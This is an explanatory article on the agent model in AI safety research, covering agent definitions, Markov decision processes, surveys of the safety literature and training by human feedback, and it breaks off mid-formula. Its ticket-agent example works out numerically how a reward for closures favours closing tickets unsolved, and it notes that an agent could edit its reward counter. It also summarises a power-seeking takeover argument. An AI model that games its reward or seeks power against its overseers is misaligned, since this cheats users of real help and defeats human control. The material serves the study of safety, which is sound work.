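# The Agent Assumption in AI Safety Research

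## What an intelligent agent is and which AI methods go into one

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A chess program, a self-driving car and a program that handles customers' complaints can all count as agents, although their builders may have used very different techniques. AI safety research, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, relies heavily on this idea. Researchers usually assume that a system perceives, learns, plans and acts towards a goal, then work out what it would do, often without specifying how it would be built.

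That starting point, the agent assumption, is a modelling choice. Economists make a similar choice when they treat a firm as a single profit-maximiser, which helps explain prices but not conflicts between departments. Whether the choice is good depends on the system and the question.

Safety researchers inherited the model from the wider field of AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the field had spent about twenty years on the problems of building intelligent agents. They also stated the aim of safety work, which is that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". The central part of this problem is usually called alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its designers or users actually want.

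### The textbook definition

Russell and Norvig (1995) organised their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* around agents, and later editions kept that structure. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in the third edition (2010) gives the standard definition of an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A software agent senses by reading keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by writing files and sending packets.

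The chapter's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple agent sucks up dirt when its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A table could describe this behaviour completely by listing the action for every possible history of perceptions. Russell and Norvig call this mapping from histories to actions the agent function, and the software that implements it the agent program.

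Whether the vacuum agent is any good depends on a performance measure, which its designer supplies and which scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. For each possible history of perceptions, a rational agent selects the action with the highest expected score, given that history and whatever knowledge its designer built in. Because the standard is the expected score and not the actual one, a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door falling from a passing airliner still acted rationally. If the cleaner scores a point per clean square at each of 1,000 steps, and clean squares stay clean, the simple vacuum agent is rational, since no other agent has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for every movement, the same agent, unchanged, is irrational, because it keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

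The phrase "can view as" is important to the definition because Russell and Norvig treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. A pocket calculator counts as an agent because it perceives the keys "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying "4", but viewing it this way does not help anyone understand calculators.

The definition is broad even among systems that people do call AI. Russell and Norvig list a medical diagnosis system as an agent. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) sorts AI systems into ten kinds and puts a medical diagnostic model under "estimators", next to face recognition, keeping "agent" for systems such as self-driving cars and robotic cleaners. Which classification is right depends on the job, as Russell and Norvig's own distinction between episodic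 and sequential environments shows. An environment is episodic if each perception calls for one action that has no bearing on what comes next, and sequential if a choice now changes the choices available later. The same software might pick a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, which is episodic, or order a test, read the result, start a treatment and watch how the patient does, which is sequential.

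The sequential case matters most for safety, because a system that chooses over many steps can give something up now to gain more later, and can do damage through a chain of actions that each look harmless. It is therefore more useful to define an agent narrowly, as a system that takes in observations and chooses actions towards a goal over a series of steps. This definition excludes the one-shot diagnostic model and the calculator.

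### The kind of system and the methods inside it

People often confuse what kind of system something is with how its builders made it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call kinds of system, such as agents and classifiers, artefacts, and they call the methods used to build them, such as neural networks and tree search, techniques. The two are hard to keep apart even when the distinction is explicit. The researchers themselves list search engines both as an example of a system that retrieves things and as an example of a retrieval technique.

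The distinction matters because some safety problems come from the kind of system and others from the method used to build it. Take a classifier, a system that assigns inputs to categories. If its builders used a decision tree with simple tests on the original data, anyone can follow how it reached a decision. If they used a deep neural network, which consists of layers of numerical units with connection strengths adjusted by training, nobody can do so without serious research. Both systems are classifiers, so the difficulty comes from the method. An agent that obstructs its own off switch, by contrast, would be a problem whatever method produced that behaviour, although the method would affect how people found out about it and what they could do.

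The distinction between an agent function and an agent program illustrates the same point more abstractly. In principle, a designer could build any agent as a lookup table. But Russell and Norvig calculate that a table for one hour of driving, with a single camera as the only sensor, would need more than 10^250,000,000,000 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. The designer therefore has to find a small program that produces the same behaviour as the table. Russell and Norvig compare this to square roots, which engineers once looked up in printed tables and a calculator now computes with five lines of code. Someone who only needs the answer can ignore the difference between the two methods. Researchers who make the agent assumption are similarly betting that they can say a fair amount about what a system will do while ignoring how it works inside.

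In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring a larger total reward. A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. It can produce whole documents by adding each prediction to its input and predicting again. Neither term names a kind of system in the sense above, so knowing that something is a language model doesn't settle whether it is an agent. The same language model can sort email into spam and not-spam, translate a letter, or be part of an agent that books flights.

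Most agents combine several methods. One example is AlphaZero, the program for chess, shogi and Go that DeepMind presented in 2017. Given a board position, its neural network estimates a probability for each legal move and predicts who will win. A tree search then simulates play from that position, using the network's outputs to decide which lines to explore further, and the program plays the move the search favours. AlphaZero is trained by reinforcement learning. It plays against itself and adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to the search's choices and to the actual results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues place neural networks, Monte Carlo search and reinforcement learning under three different headings in their list of fourteen technique categories. The network could play without the search, and would play much better than the search could without the network, but people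 who discuss AlphaZero as an agent mean the combination.

A robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office is a looser combination. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. The robot has separate components for interpreting sensor data, navigating, and controlling its arm and gripper. Reinforcement learning handles only the top-level decision, whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. Sutton and Barto use the word "agent" only for the component that makes this decision, though a visitor to the office would surely use it for the whole robot. Both uses are legitimate, but the choice between them matters for the formal model below.

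### The parts of an agent

Textbooks agree fairly well on what goes into an agent, though they divide it up differently. Nilsson's 1998 textbook *Artificial Intelligence* starts with elementary agents that only react and adds abilities step by step, introducing neural networks, heuristic search, planning and language understanding. *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (Corbacho, 2019) summarises the book's agents as some combination of perception, the integration of perception with action, control of action, planning, and learning. Five components cover most of what safety researchers argue about: an objective, learning, a world model, planning, and a means of action.

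The objective is what the designers specify for the system to achieve, whether as a reward function, a performance measure or a written instruction. It may differ from the system's goal, which is what its behaviour aims at. The objective also need not exist inside the machine. The vacuum agent above is rational under the clean-squares measure, but its program is three lines of if-then rules that do not contain that measure. It would be wrong to infer from the agent's excellent behaviour that it contains a representation of cleanliness.

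An agent uses its world model to predict what will happen. Russell and Norvig explain that the model includes two kinds of knowledge: how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will be closer in a moment) and how the agent's own actions change it (turning the wheel clockwise turns the car right). Planning is choosing actions by comparing their predicted results. They give the example of an automated taxi behind a car that brakes. A reflex agent simply follows a rule to brake when it sees brake lights. A planning agent infers from the lights that the car in front will slow down, works out that only braking will avoid a collision, and brakes.

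The two taxis do the same thing here, but the planning agent's extra effort becomes useful when something changes. If it starts to rain, the planning agent updates one piece of knowledge about how its brakes perform and all the relevant behaviour adjusts, whereas the reflex agent's designers have to rewrite many rules. If the passenger wants to go somewhere else, the planning agent needs only a new destination. The reflex agent needs new rules about where to turn, because its old ones work only for the old address. Engineers want planning agents because of this flexibility. But since an agent's knowledge and goal can be changed separately, a taxi that knows the city thoroughly can drive just as competently to the wrong place.

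A destination is a crude goal, since a car either reaches it or does not, and many routes lead there. An agent needs a finer scale to trade speed against safety, or to choose between a likely small gain and an unlikely large one. Economists and computer scientists call this scale a utility function. It gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability.

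Learning can change any of these parts based on experience. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, a learning agent has a component that acts, a critic that scores how well the agent is doing, a learning component that uses those scores to make improvements, and a component that suggests experiments. If the taxi swerves left across three lanes and other drivers swear at it, the critic registers their reaction, and the learning component adds a rule against doing it again. Later the taxi might experiment by trying its brakes on different road surfaces. The critic is necessary because perceptions alone don't show whether an outcome is good. A chess program may perceive that it has delivered checkmate, but it needs a performance standard to classify that as a good result.

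An agent's means of action are whatever lets its choices affect anything, such as motors, a screen or permission to send email. A program that recommends walking, for example, needs a machine with legs. The means of action often determine how much harm a system can do, so the same program poses different risks with and without access to a bank account.

| Component | Reflex vacuum cleaner | AlphaZero | Automated taxi |
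|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Clean squares over time; absent from the program itself | Win the game | Safe, fast, legal and comfortable trips; profit |
| Learning | None | Reinforcement learning from games against itself | Feedback from passengers and other drivers |
| World model | None | The rules of the game | How traffic moves, what steering and braking do |
| Planning | None | Tree search | Comparing routes and manoeuvres |
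| Means of action | Move, suck | Legal moves | Steering, accelerator, brake, horn, display |

These are roles, and a real system need not have a separate part for each. Russell and colleagues see an advantage in designs that do, because if engineers can prove something about each module, they may be able to combine the proofs into a guarantee about the whole agent. But a neural network produced by one long training run is not divided into labelled modules. It may contain something that works as a world model or a planner, or it may rely on a very large set of reflexes, and its behaviour will not always show which. The standard diagram of an agent, when applied to such a network, is therefore a hypothesis about how the network works.

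### The formal model

Most mathematical work on agents uses a framework called the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe as follows. Time passes in discrete steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent receives information about that state and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, which is a single number, and moves to a new state.

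The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The environment can then be described by one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ and receiving reward r after taking action a in state s. In the simplest version of the model, the agent observes the state itself. More often, it gets a partial or noisy observation. A taxi's cameras, for example, cannot show what other drivers are thinking. The agent then has to remember earlier observations and infer the rest.

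A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Sutton and Barto write it as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. Reinforcement learning methods change the policy as the agent gains experience.

The can-collecting robot is a simple example of this framework. It has two states, high battery and low battery. Searching collects more cans than waiting but drains the battery. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it. When the battery is low, searching could bring in more cans or lead to a rescue, so the best action depends on the probabilities.

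What remains is to say what "doing well" means over a long run. Adding up the rewards works for a game that ends. For a task with no end the sum can be infinite, and then every halfway decent policy ties with every other. The usual remedy is to discount. Pick a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and count each reward for a little less the later it arrives. If r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second and so on, the discounted return is

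G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

or, in short, the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A steady reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is finite as long as γ is below 1. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. An agent can therefore judge an action by the immediate reward and the value of the situation the action leads to, without tracing the whole future. Much of reinforcement learning consists of estimating those values.

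Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward signal. They support this with successful examples, such as rewarding a walking robot for forward motion or subtracting a point for each step an agent takes before escaping a maze. These examples are good evidence that the format is useful, but weaker evidence that it fits every purpose people have. The reward defines the agent's goal within the formalism, but in a trained system it is part of the objective the designers wrote down, and the finished system may aim at something else.

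### The ticket agent

Suppose a software company hands its customer support to an agent made up of a language model and ordinary software that lets the model read messages, look things up, reply, and mark requests as closed. Requests arrive as tickets, and the queue is never empty. The company wants its customers' problems solved, but it can easily count only closed tickets. The agent therefore earns a reward of 1 for each ticket it closes and nothing for anything else, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

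When a new ticket arrives, the agent has two options. It can close the ticket unsolved, which takes one step and earns a reward of 1. Or it can solve the problem in one step, which earns no reward, and close the ticket in a second step, which earns 1.

If the agent always closes tickets unsolved, it earns 1 at every step, and its return is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If it always solves them, it earns 1 at every second step, starting with the second:

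0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.7.

The best policy under this reward solves no tickets, and even solving one occasionally lowers the return. Let V be the return the agent can expect from the next new ticket onwards. Closing the current ticket unsolved is worth 1 + 0.9V, and solving it is worth 0.9 + 0.81V. The first is larger whenever V is zero or more, and V cannot be negative here because no reward is negative. With V at 10, solving one ticket and then going back to closing tickets unsolved yields 9 instead of 10.

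A more patient agent would still close tickets without solving them. The return from doing so is (1 + γ)/γ times the return from solving them, which is about 2.1 times at γ = 0.9 and never less than twice as much. Changing the reward could change the result. If a solved ticket earned a reward of 2.2 and an unsolved one still earned 1, solving would have a slightly higher return at γ = 0.9, 10.4 against 10. But someone would then have to tell solved tickets from unsolved ones, and the company chose to count closures because that was difficult.

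The problem gets slightly worse if disappointed customers write in again, because each complaint becomes a new ticket worth another point. Russell and Norvig give a similar example, in which a vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up. The rational way for it to score well is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Safety researchers call this general pattern specification gaming, or reward hacking. Russell and Norvig advise measuring what one wants in the environment, in this case a clean floor, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave.

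The calculation does not depend on the language model, so it would give the same result for an agent built from hand-written rules or by a method nobody has invented yet. This generality is a large part of the agent assumption's appeal, because it lets researchers find the fault in the objective before building anything. However, the calculation identifies the best policy under the reward, which a training run may never find. A language model trained on millions of examples of people being helpful might start out solving tickets and continue to do so if training never pushed it hard enough towards the alternative. Researchers have to look at the method to know whether that would happen.

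### What the model takes for granted

The formal model needs a boundary between the agent and its environment, and Sutton and Barto place outside the agent anything it cannot change arbitrarily. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually count as part of the environment, as a person's muscles would. The computation of the reward always does, even when it happens inside the same body, because the reward defines the task. The boundary can otherwise move to suit the purpose. A driver's actions might be movements of the pedals, twitches of muscle, or choices of where to go. For the ticket agent, the model places the count of closed tickets in the environment. On the company's computers, however, the count is a field in a database, and an agent with permission to edit it could raise the number without closing any tickets. The model assumes that this cannot happen, so someone has to make sure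 that it can't.

The model also requires an objective that does not change. Russell and Norvig say that the critic's standard must be fixed, and that one should think of it as outside the agent, so that the agent cannot adjust the standard to suit its own behaviour. This is sensible engineering, but people change their minds. Within a week of reading the complaints, the company will want to reward something else, and the calculation above does not allow for this because it treats a closed ticket as worth 1 forever. A modeller can add the possibility of a change to the description of the environment. The agent will then treat the coming change as one more fact that affects its return, and whether it should do so is a serious question in its own right.

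Finally, there is only one decision-maker. Everyone else is part of the environment, which responds with fixed probabilities given by the function p. But customers change how they respond, and those whose tickets are repeatedly closed without a fix learn to write "DO NOT CLOSE" in the subject line. Russell and Norvig suggest treating something as another agent when its behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure that depends on what the first agent does. A chess opponent meets this test. So do other drivers, who make the taxi's world partly cooperative, since nobody wants a crash, and partly competitive, since two cars cannot share a parking space. A second ticket agent on the same queue also meets it, because neither agent can close a ticket the other has already closed. If both are still learning, each one's environment changes as the other improves, so a single fixed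 p no longer describes it.

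## How widely safety research assumes agents, and the reasons given

A 2020 study by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues is the most direct attempt to find out, by counting papers, how much of AI safety research relies on this model. They sorted a large archive of writing about AI by their ten kinds of system and fourteen categories of technique, to see which systems safety researchers wrote about.

### The 2020 count

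The archive, AI Topics, belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and automatically collects papers, news and blog posts. It supplied about 111,000 documents, of which about 11,000 were research and most of the rest media coverage. A filter of more than 100 safety terms kept about 21,000, but only about 1,500 were research papers. The researchers also grouped safety problems into 22 issues, ranging from privacy to self-modification. They counted how many safety papers from 2010 to 2018 mentioned each issue together with each technique, and each issue together with each kind of system.

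Papers discussed agents alongside by far the widest range of issues. They discussed value alignment, and the problem of supervising a system when human attention is scarce, only in connection with reinforcement learning. Adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a system fail) came up only with neural networks. Reinforcement learning is mainly a way of building agents, so anyone who looked up alignment in this archive would have found little besides work about agents.

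Safety research also followed trends in AI research. In the longer record, from 1970 to 2017, systems that retrieve answers from a store of knowledge, such as expert systems, dominated AI research in the late 1980s and safety research in the early 1990s. Agents became prominent in AI research in the late 1990s and peaked in safety research in the early 2000s. From several such pairs of peaks, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimated that safety researchers take up a kind of system about five years after the rest of the field. If that is right, the focus on agents partly reflects what was popular a few years earlier, and a system's popularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

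The most common issue in the same study was by far reliability and robustness, followed by trust and transparency, privacy, and how systems cope with changed conditions. All of these apply to classifiers as much as to agents. Agents were also among the most written-about systems in AI generally, so they would appear alongside more issues whether or not they were more hazardous. The researchers took the imbalance as a reason to do more safety work on other kinds of system.

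The method was also fairly crude. The count relied on matching words, and the terms for estimators included "decision-making", so a paper about how agents make decisions could raise the estimator total. The research counted included articles from *New Scientist* and *MIT Technology Review*. The five-year lag comes from comparing smoothed curves, and the 1,500 papers span 48 years, an average of only about thirty a year.

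The study may understate how common the agent assumption was. The clearest sign is that the researchers found no connection between reinforcement learning and safe exploration, the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without doing damage on the way. They called this surprising and suggested that the archive might not cover the venues where such work appears. If so, the archive undercounts research on agents.

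### Later mappings of the literature

The data end in 2018, before language models became the centre of the field. The study found that conversational systems were slightly less prominent in safety-related media coverage than in AI coverage generally, which would be surprising today. Several newer mappings exist, but most sort papers by risk or topic rather than by kind of system, so they provide only indirect evidence.

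*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers collected up to November 2023. The most common concern was noise and outliers, meaning poor performance on corrupted or unusual data. The least common of the eight categories was "undesirable behavior", which included work on whether agents accept correction and on agents that can modify their own code. Yet when the review mapped which terms occur together, safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters, concerned mostly with controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments. Much of this seems to be literature that the 2020 archive missed.

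Their search also shaped these results. One of its three safety terms was "robust", which brings in many papers on noisy data, and the review left out most preprints and all of the online forums where some safety researchers do much of their arguing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) later added 1,397 papers by safety organisations and individual researchers, extending the collection to July 2025. In the larger collection, the most common risk was misspecification, a broad category that covers wrong design choices and faulty evaluation. Reinforcement learning was among the subjects that most distinguished safety papers from papers on AI ethics. But the categories describe risks and remedies, so they don't show how many of the 1,780 papers were about agents.

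*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% concerned better ways to train models on human feedback, and 24% concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. Three papers dealt with AI systems that seek power, and none dealt with the safety of several AI systems interacting.

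It is hard to say whether the work on human feedback assumes an agent. Its best-known technique uses reinforcement learning, a method from research on agents, to make a model's answers more like those people prefer. But the finished system may simply answer a question and stop.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers work on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, more bluntly describes research on the safety and reliability of agents as "notably absent" at AI companies, despite a boom in applications. This may partly reflect how papers were classified, since those on related behaviour, such as models flattering their users, went under alignment and other headings. Neither mapping could count the safety research that companies do but never publish.

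*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises a survey of the alignment literature by Kirchner and colleagues, which is the closest thing to a newer count of research by kind of system. The survey separates "agent alignment", about systems trained to perform complex actions, from "tool alignment", about classifiers and other systems that are not agents. It places the alignment of language models under tools, which was reasonable at the time, but developers now build agents around the same models.

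The largest mapping, *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers 69,290 papers and sorts them into ethics, frontier safety, reliability and explainability, or none of these. The frontier safety category would include both a paper about an agent that escapes control and a paper about a chatbot that helps someone make a chemical weapon.

Judging by these counts, researchers who write about alignment, or about a system's goals and whether people can control it, usually have an agent in mind. Safety research as a whole probably does not assume agents, because so much of it is about noisy data, interpretability and human feedback.

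### What researchers said about their own assumptions

The research priorities that Russell and colleagues published in 2015 include many short-term topics, such as jobs, legal liability and privacy, that do not depend on AI systems being agents. The long-term half is largely about systems that select actions, pursue tasks and might avoid being switched off. It briefly mentions advanced systems that "cannot be easily described in the standard agent formalism", such as powerful prediction systems and theorem provers.

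*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. It calls the rational-agent framework "pervasive" in the study of AI, and it describes the problems it collects in terms of agents. Reliability means making an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it. Intelligibility means building agents whose decisions people can understand, although the same problem applies equally to a medical classifier. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) includes the assumption in the name of its subject, the "agent alignment problem", which is the problem of creating agents that behave as their users intend.

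The same year, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, then safety researchers at DeepMind, took a list of assumptions behind safety work in machine learning and scored each from 1 to 10, both for how much the work relied on it and for how likely it was to hold for general AI. They were responding to a worry that changes in AI methods might make safety research irrelevant, just as cars did to the work of 1890s city planners on clearing horse manure from the streets. Other safety work could remain useful, as brakes and seat belts for carriages would have been for cars.

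They agreed that safety work relied strongly on reinforcement learning, and said they would be very surprised if general AI did not fit that framework. But they defined reinforcement learning broadly, as any arrangement in which an agent interacts with an environment and receives some kind of reward. This definition includes even methods that imitate evolution, so they were confident in the agent model rather than a particular algorithm. They were less confident that agents would keep choosing from a fixed list of separate actions, and thought that much of the work on designing good objectives would still apply if the learning method changed.

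An audience member pointed out that the list left out the assumption that agent and environment are separate. Krakovna thought that safety work relied heavily on this assumption and that it was only moderately likely to hold up. The scores came from only two researchers at one laboratory, who described them as quick intuitive judgements. Still, the omission of such a central assumption suggests how natural the agent model had become.

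### Reasons for assuming an agent: it fits any method

Safety researchers give several reasons for starting from agents. Each reason might justify concentrating on agents, or it might only justify studying them along with other systems.

The most theoretical reason for assuming agents is generality, which the ticket agent's calculation illustrated. Everitt and colleagues explain that generality matters for AGI because researchers want to predict the behaviour of machines that do not exist yet, and can only guess at their technology, algorithms and structure. Researchers can still draw conclusions from a model that leaves all of these open.

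The best example is the definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. In words, it reads: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version gives every policy π a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of an agent following policy π in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that does fairly well almost everywhere earns credit for nearly every term of the sum, while a program that plays perfect chess and fails at everything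 else does so for very few.

The formula applies equally to people and machines and does not specify a method, such as neural networks or search. Everitt and colleagues, including Hutter, argue that the formula measures what matters for control. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with the higher score will typically get its way, so people should worry about machines that score higher than they do and have different goals. Theorists have also studied AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, and adapted it to questions such as what an agent would do if it could modify itself.

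Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. These defects are tolerable in a theoretical ideal. A more serious problem is that the definition applies only to agents, so it can measure how intelligent an agent is but cannot show that the most capable AI systems will be agents. One could treat a theorem prover as an agent whose environment rewards proofs, but one could treat a calculator as an agent too, and neither description would explain much.

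Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that people usually picture general AI as an agent, but see no reason why other kinds of system, such as optimisers or systems that extend a person's abilities, could not also become more general. Everitt and colleagues also report dissent, including Weinbaum and Veitas's 2016 critique of the agent assumption behind most theories of AGI. The agent model is a good starting point when the method is unknown because it fits any method, but that doesn't justify ignoring systems it describes badly.

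### Acting over many steps

Some hazards arise only when a system acts repeatedly, because an error in one step can affect later steps. A spam filter that mislabels one message judges the next just as well as before. But if the ticket agent misreads the refund rules and writes in a customer's record that she is owed money, it may read that record the next day, treat it as fact and pay her. If it then stores the case as an example of good service, other customers will get refunds too. The number of steps alone does not explain these hazards. If a system errs once in a hundred times, a hundred separate predictions have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including at least one error, and so do a hundred steps by an agent.

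In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues identify this persistence as a risk in itself. A system that runs for a long time without a reset has time to drift from its design, meet conditions its designers did not expect, and carry out a long-term strategy its operator has overlooked. The ability to predict also affects safety. A system without a world model may score very well in a game but cannot anticipate that an action will lead to a dangerous situation. A system with a world model can avoid the danger, but if it also models people's beliefs, it becomes better at deceiving them.

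*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system tends to be more agentic when its designers specify what it should achieve but not how, when it affects the world without a person in between, when it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and when it plans over a long period. A spam filter has little of any of these characteristics. The ticket agent has a fair amount of the first two, since nobody tells it how to handle each complaint and it closes tickets without asking. Considering the characteristics separately seems more useful than arguing over whether a system is really an agent, because each one suggests a different precaution. For instance, requiring a person to approve refunds makes the system's impact less direct without changing anything else about it.

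A system that only makes predictions can also become part of a multi-step process if people act on its outputs. The Hernández-Orallo survey describes a diagnosis assistant whose designers give it no feedback after deployment. Feedback may still reach it, because its suggestions can affect which cases doctors bring to it and how they phrase their questions. Similarly, a lender that refuses loans on a model's advice never learns whether the refused customers would have repaid, and then trains the next model on those who got loans. The model has no goal, but its errors persist because its advice determines which customers the next model learns from. The hazards of acting over many steps are therefore an equally strong reason to study agents and to study predictors together with the people who use them.

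### The gravest scenarios

Many researchers focus on agents mainly because of the severe harm they might do. In the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined whether AI systems could take power from humanity, and described three properties of systems that would be capable of it. They would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They would also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that their model would represent with reasonable accuracy what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

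A system needs all three properties for the scenario to work. AlphaZero plans better than any human chess player, but its model of the world contains only the board, so it cannot plan to stop anyone from switching it off. A language model that answers questions about history may have learned a lot about how people seize power, but this is no threat if it isn't planning anything. A system with all three properties could work out that power would help it reach its objective, whatever that was, which would make power an instrumental goal.

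Carlsmith's argument then proceeds in steps. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems, and there are strong incentives to do so. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. Some of the systems in use then seek power and cause enormous damage, and eventually people lose control permanently. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the argument would fail at the beginning if nobody needed planning systems to get the benefits of AI.

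If Carlsmith's argument is right, agents with all three properties are worth worrying about, but they are a small subset of all agents. The vacuum cleaner and the ticket agent, for example, have no strategic awareness. The argument also cannot show that other kinds of AI are less dangerous, because Carlsmith chose the three properties to fit one type of disaster. The safety risks listed by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include the efficient design of biochemical weapons and AI-assisted coups. In both cases, people could supply the goal, the plan and the understanding of power, and the AI system might only answer technical questions.

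Whether this reason justifies concentrating on agents therefore depends on how likely one thinks a takeover by AI systems is compared with disasters that people cause using AI. Someone who thinks a takeover is far more likely has good grounds for putting most of their effort into agents, while anyone less sure should divide their effort between the two risks. Carlsmith himself warned that the vagueness of the concepts involved, including agency, is one of the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead.

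### Companies now sell agents

The most practical reason to assume agents is that companies are building them and other companies are buying them. This reason has become much stronger since the early research agendas. At the 2018 discussion of assumptions, a participant argued that if there are many ways to build general AI, those with the most money and effort behind them are the most likely to succeed. On that view, the popularity of agents is some evidence about what advanced AI will look like.

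Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that the importance of a safety problem depends more on how widely people use a system than on how many researchers study it. This partly supports the focus on agents, which are widely used today, but it also supports studying other widely used systems, including the recommendation and scoring systems that firms used long before agents became fashionable.

The apparent demand for agents also depends on what sellers call an agent, and the label can do harm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some accidents with self-driving cars happened because drivers regarded the cars as agents, when the cars of the time were only meant to assist a human driver. Names such as "auto-pilot" added to the confusion. The mistake was dangerous because it led people to stop watching the road. The researchers' own examples of agents include self-driving cars, which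 shows how easy the mistake is to make.

Commercial demand is a good reason to study the agents that companies sell, but a weaker reason to study the ideal agents of formal theory. AIXI, one of these ideal agents, maximises its reward by definition. A commercial agent is typically a language model with some software around it, and its aims depend on how its developers trained the model.

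## Learning: how training gives an agent its goals

Developers write down an objective, and a program uses it to score what the system does. Training uses these scores to adjust the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Any goal the finished system has comes from a very large number of these small adjustments, not from developers installing it directly. The goal may match the objective, or it may only have seemed to match during training.

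### From a score to a habit

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the process with a thermostat that has to learn to control a room's temperature. It observes the temperature, turns a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

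A small calculation shows how the reward does this. Suppose the room is at 67°F, and a single parameter θ sets the probability p that the thermostat turns the heater on at that temperature:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0, p is 50%. After each action, a simple training method changes θ by

learning rate × reward × slope,

where the slope measures how fast the log-probability of the action just taken rises with θ. For turning the heater on, the slope is 1 − p. If the thermostat happens to turn the heater on, the room reaches 68°F and the reward is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25, and p goes up to about 56%. If the thermostat leaves the heater off, the room cools, the reward is 0 and θ stays where it was. Over many repetitions p approaches 100%.

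Training a neural network applies the same kind of rule to millions or billions of parameters at once. The rule uses the reward to change θ, but the finished thermostat works without the reward, just as the vacuum cleaner's program works without containing its performance measure. The rule also strengthens whatever the system did before the reward arrived, including anything it did by luck or for a reason that will not apply in other situations.

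### Training from human feedback

A program can easily check a temperature, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether an answer is helpful. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used human comparisons instead. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they could not compare the clips. The researchers dropped the pairs that people could not compare, fitted a reward function that predicted the other judgements, and trained the agent using that function's output as its reward.

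Developers later applied the method to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that can already follow instructions. People see a prompt x with two responses and pick one. A second network, the reward model, gives each response a number r, and the developers assume that the probability of a person choosing response A over response B is

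P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

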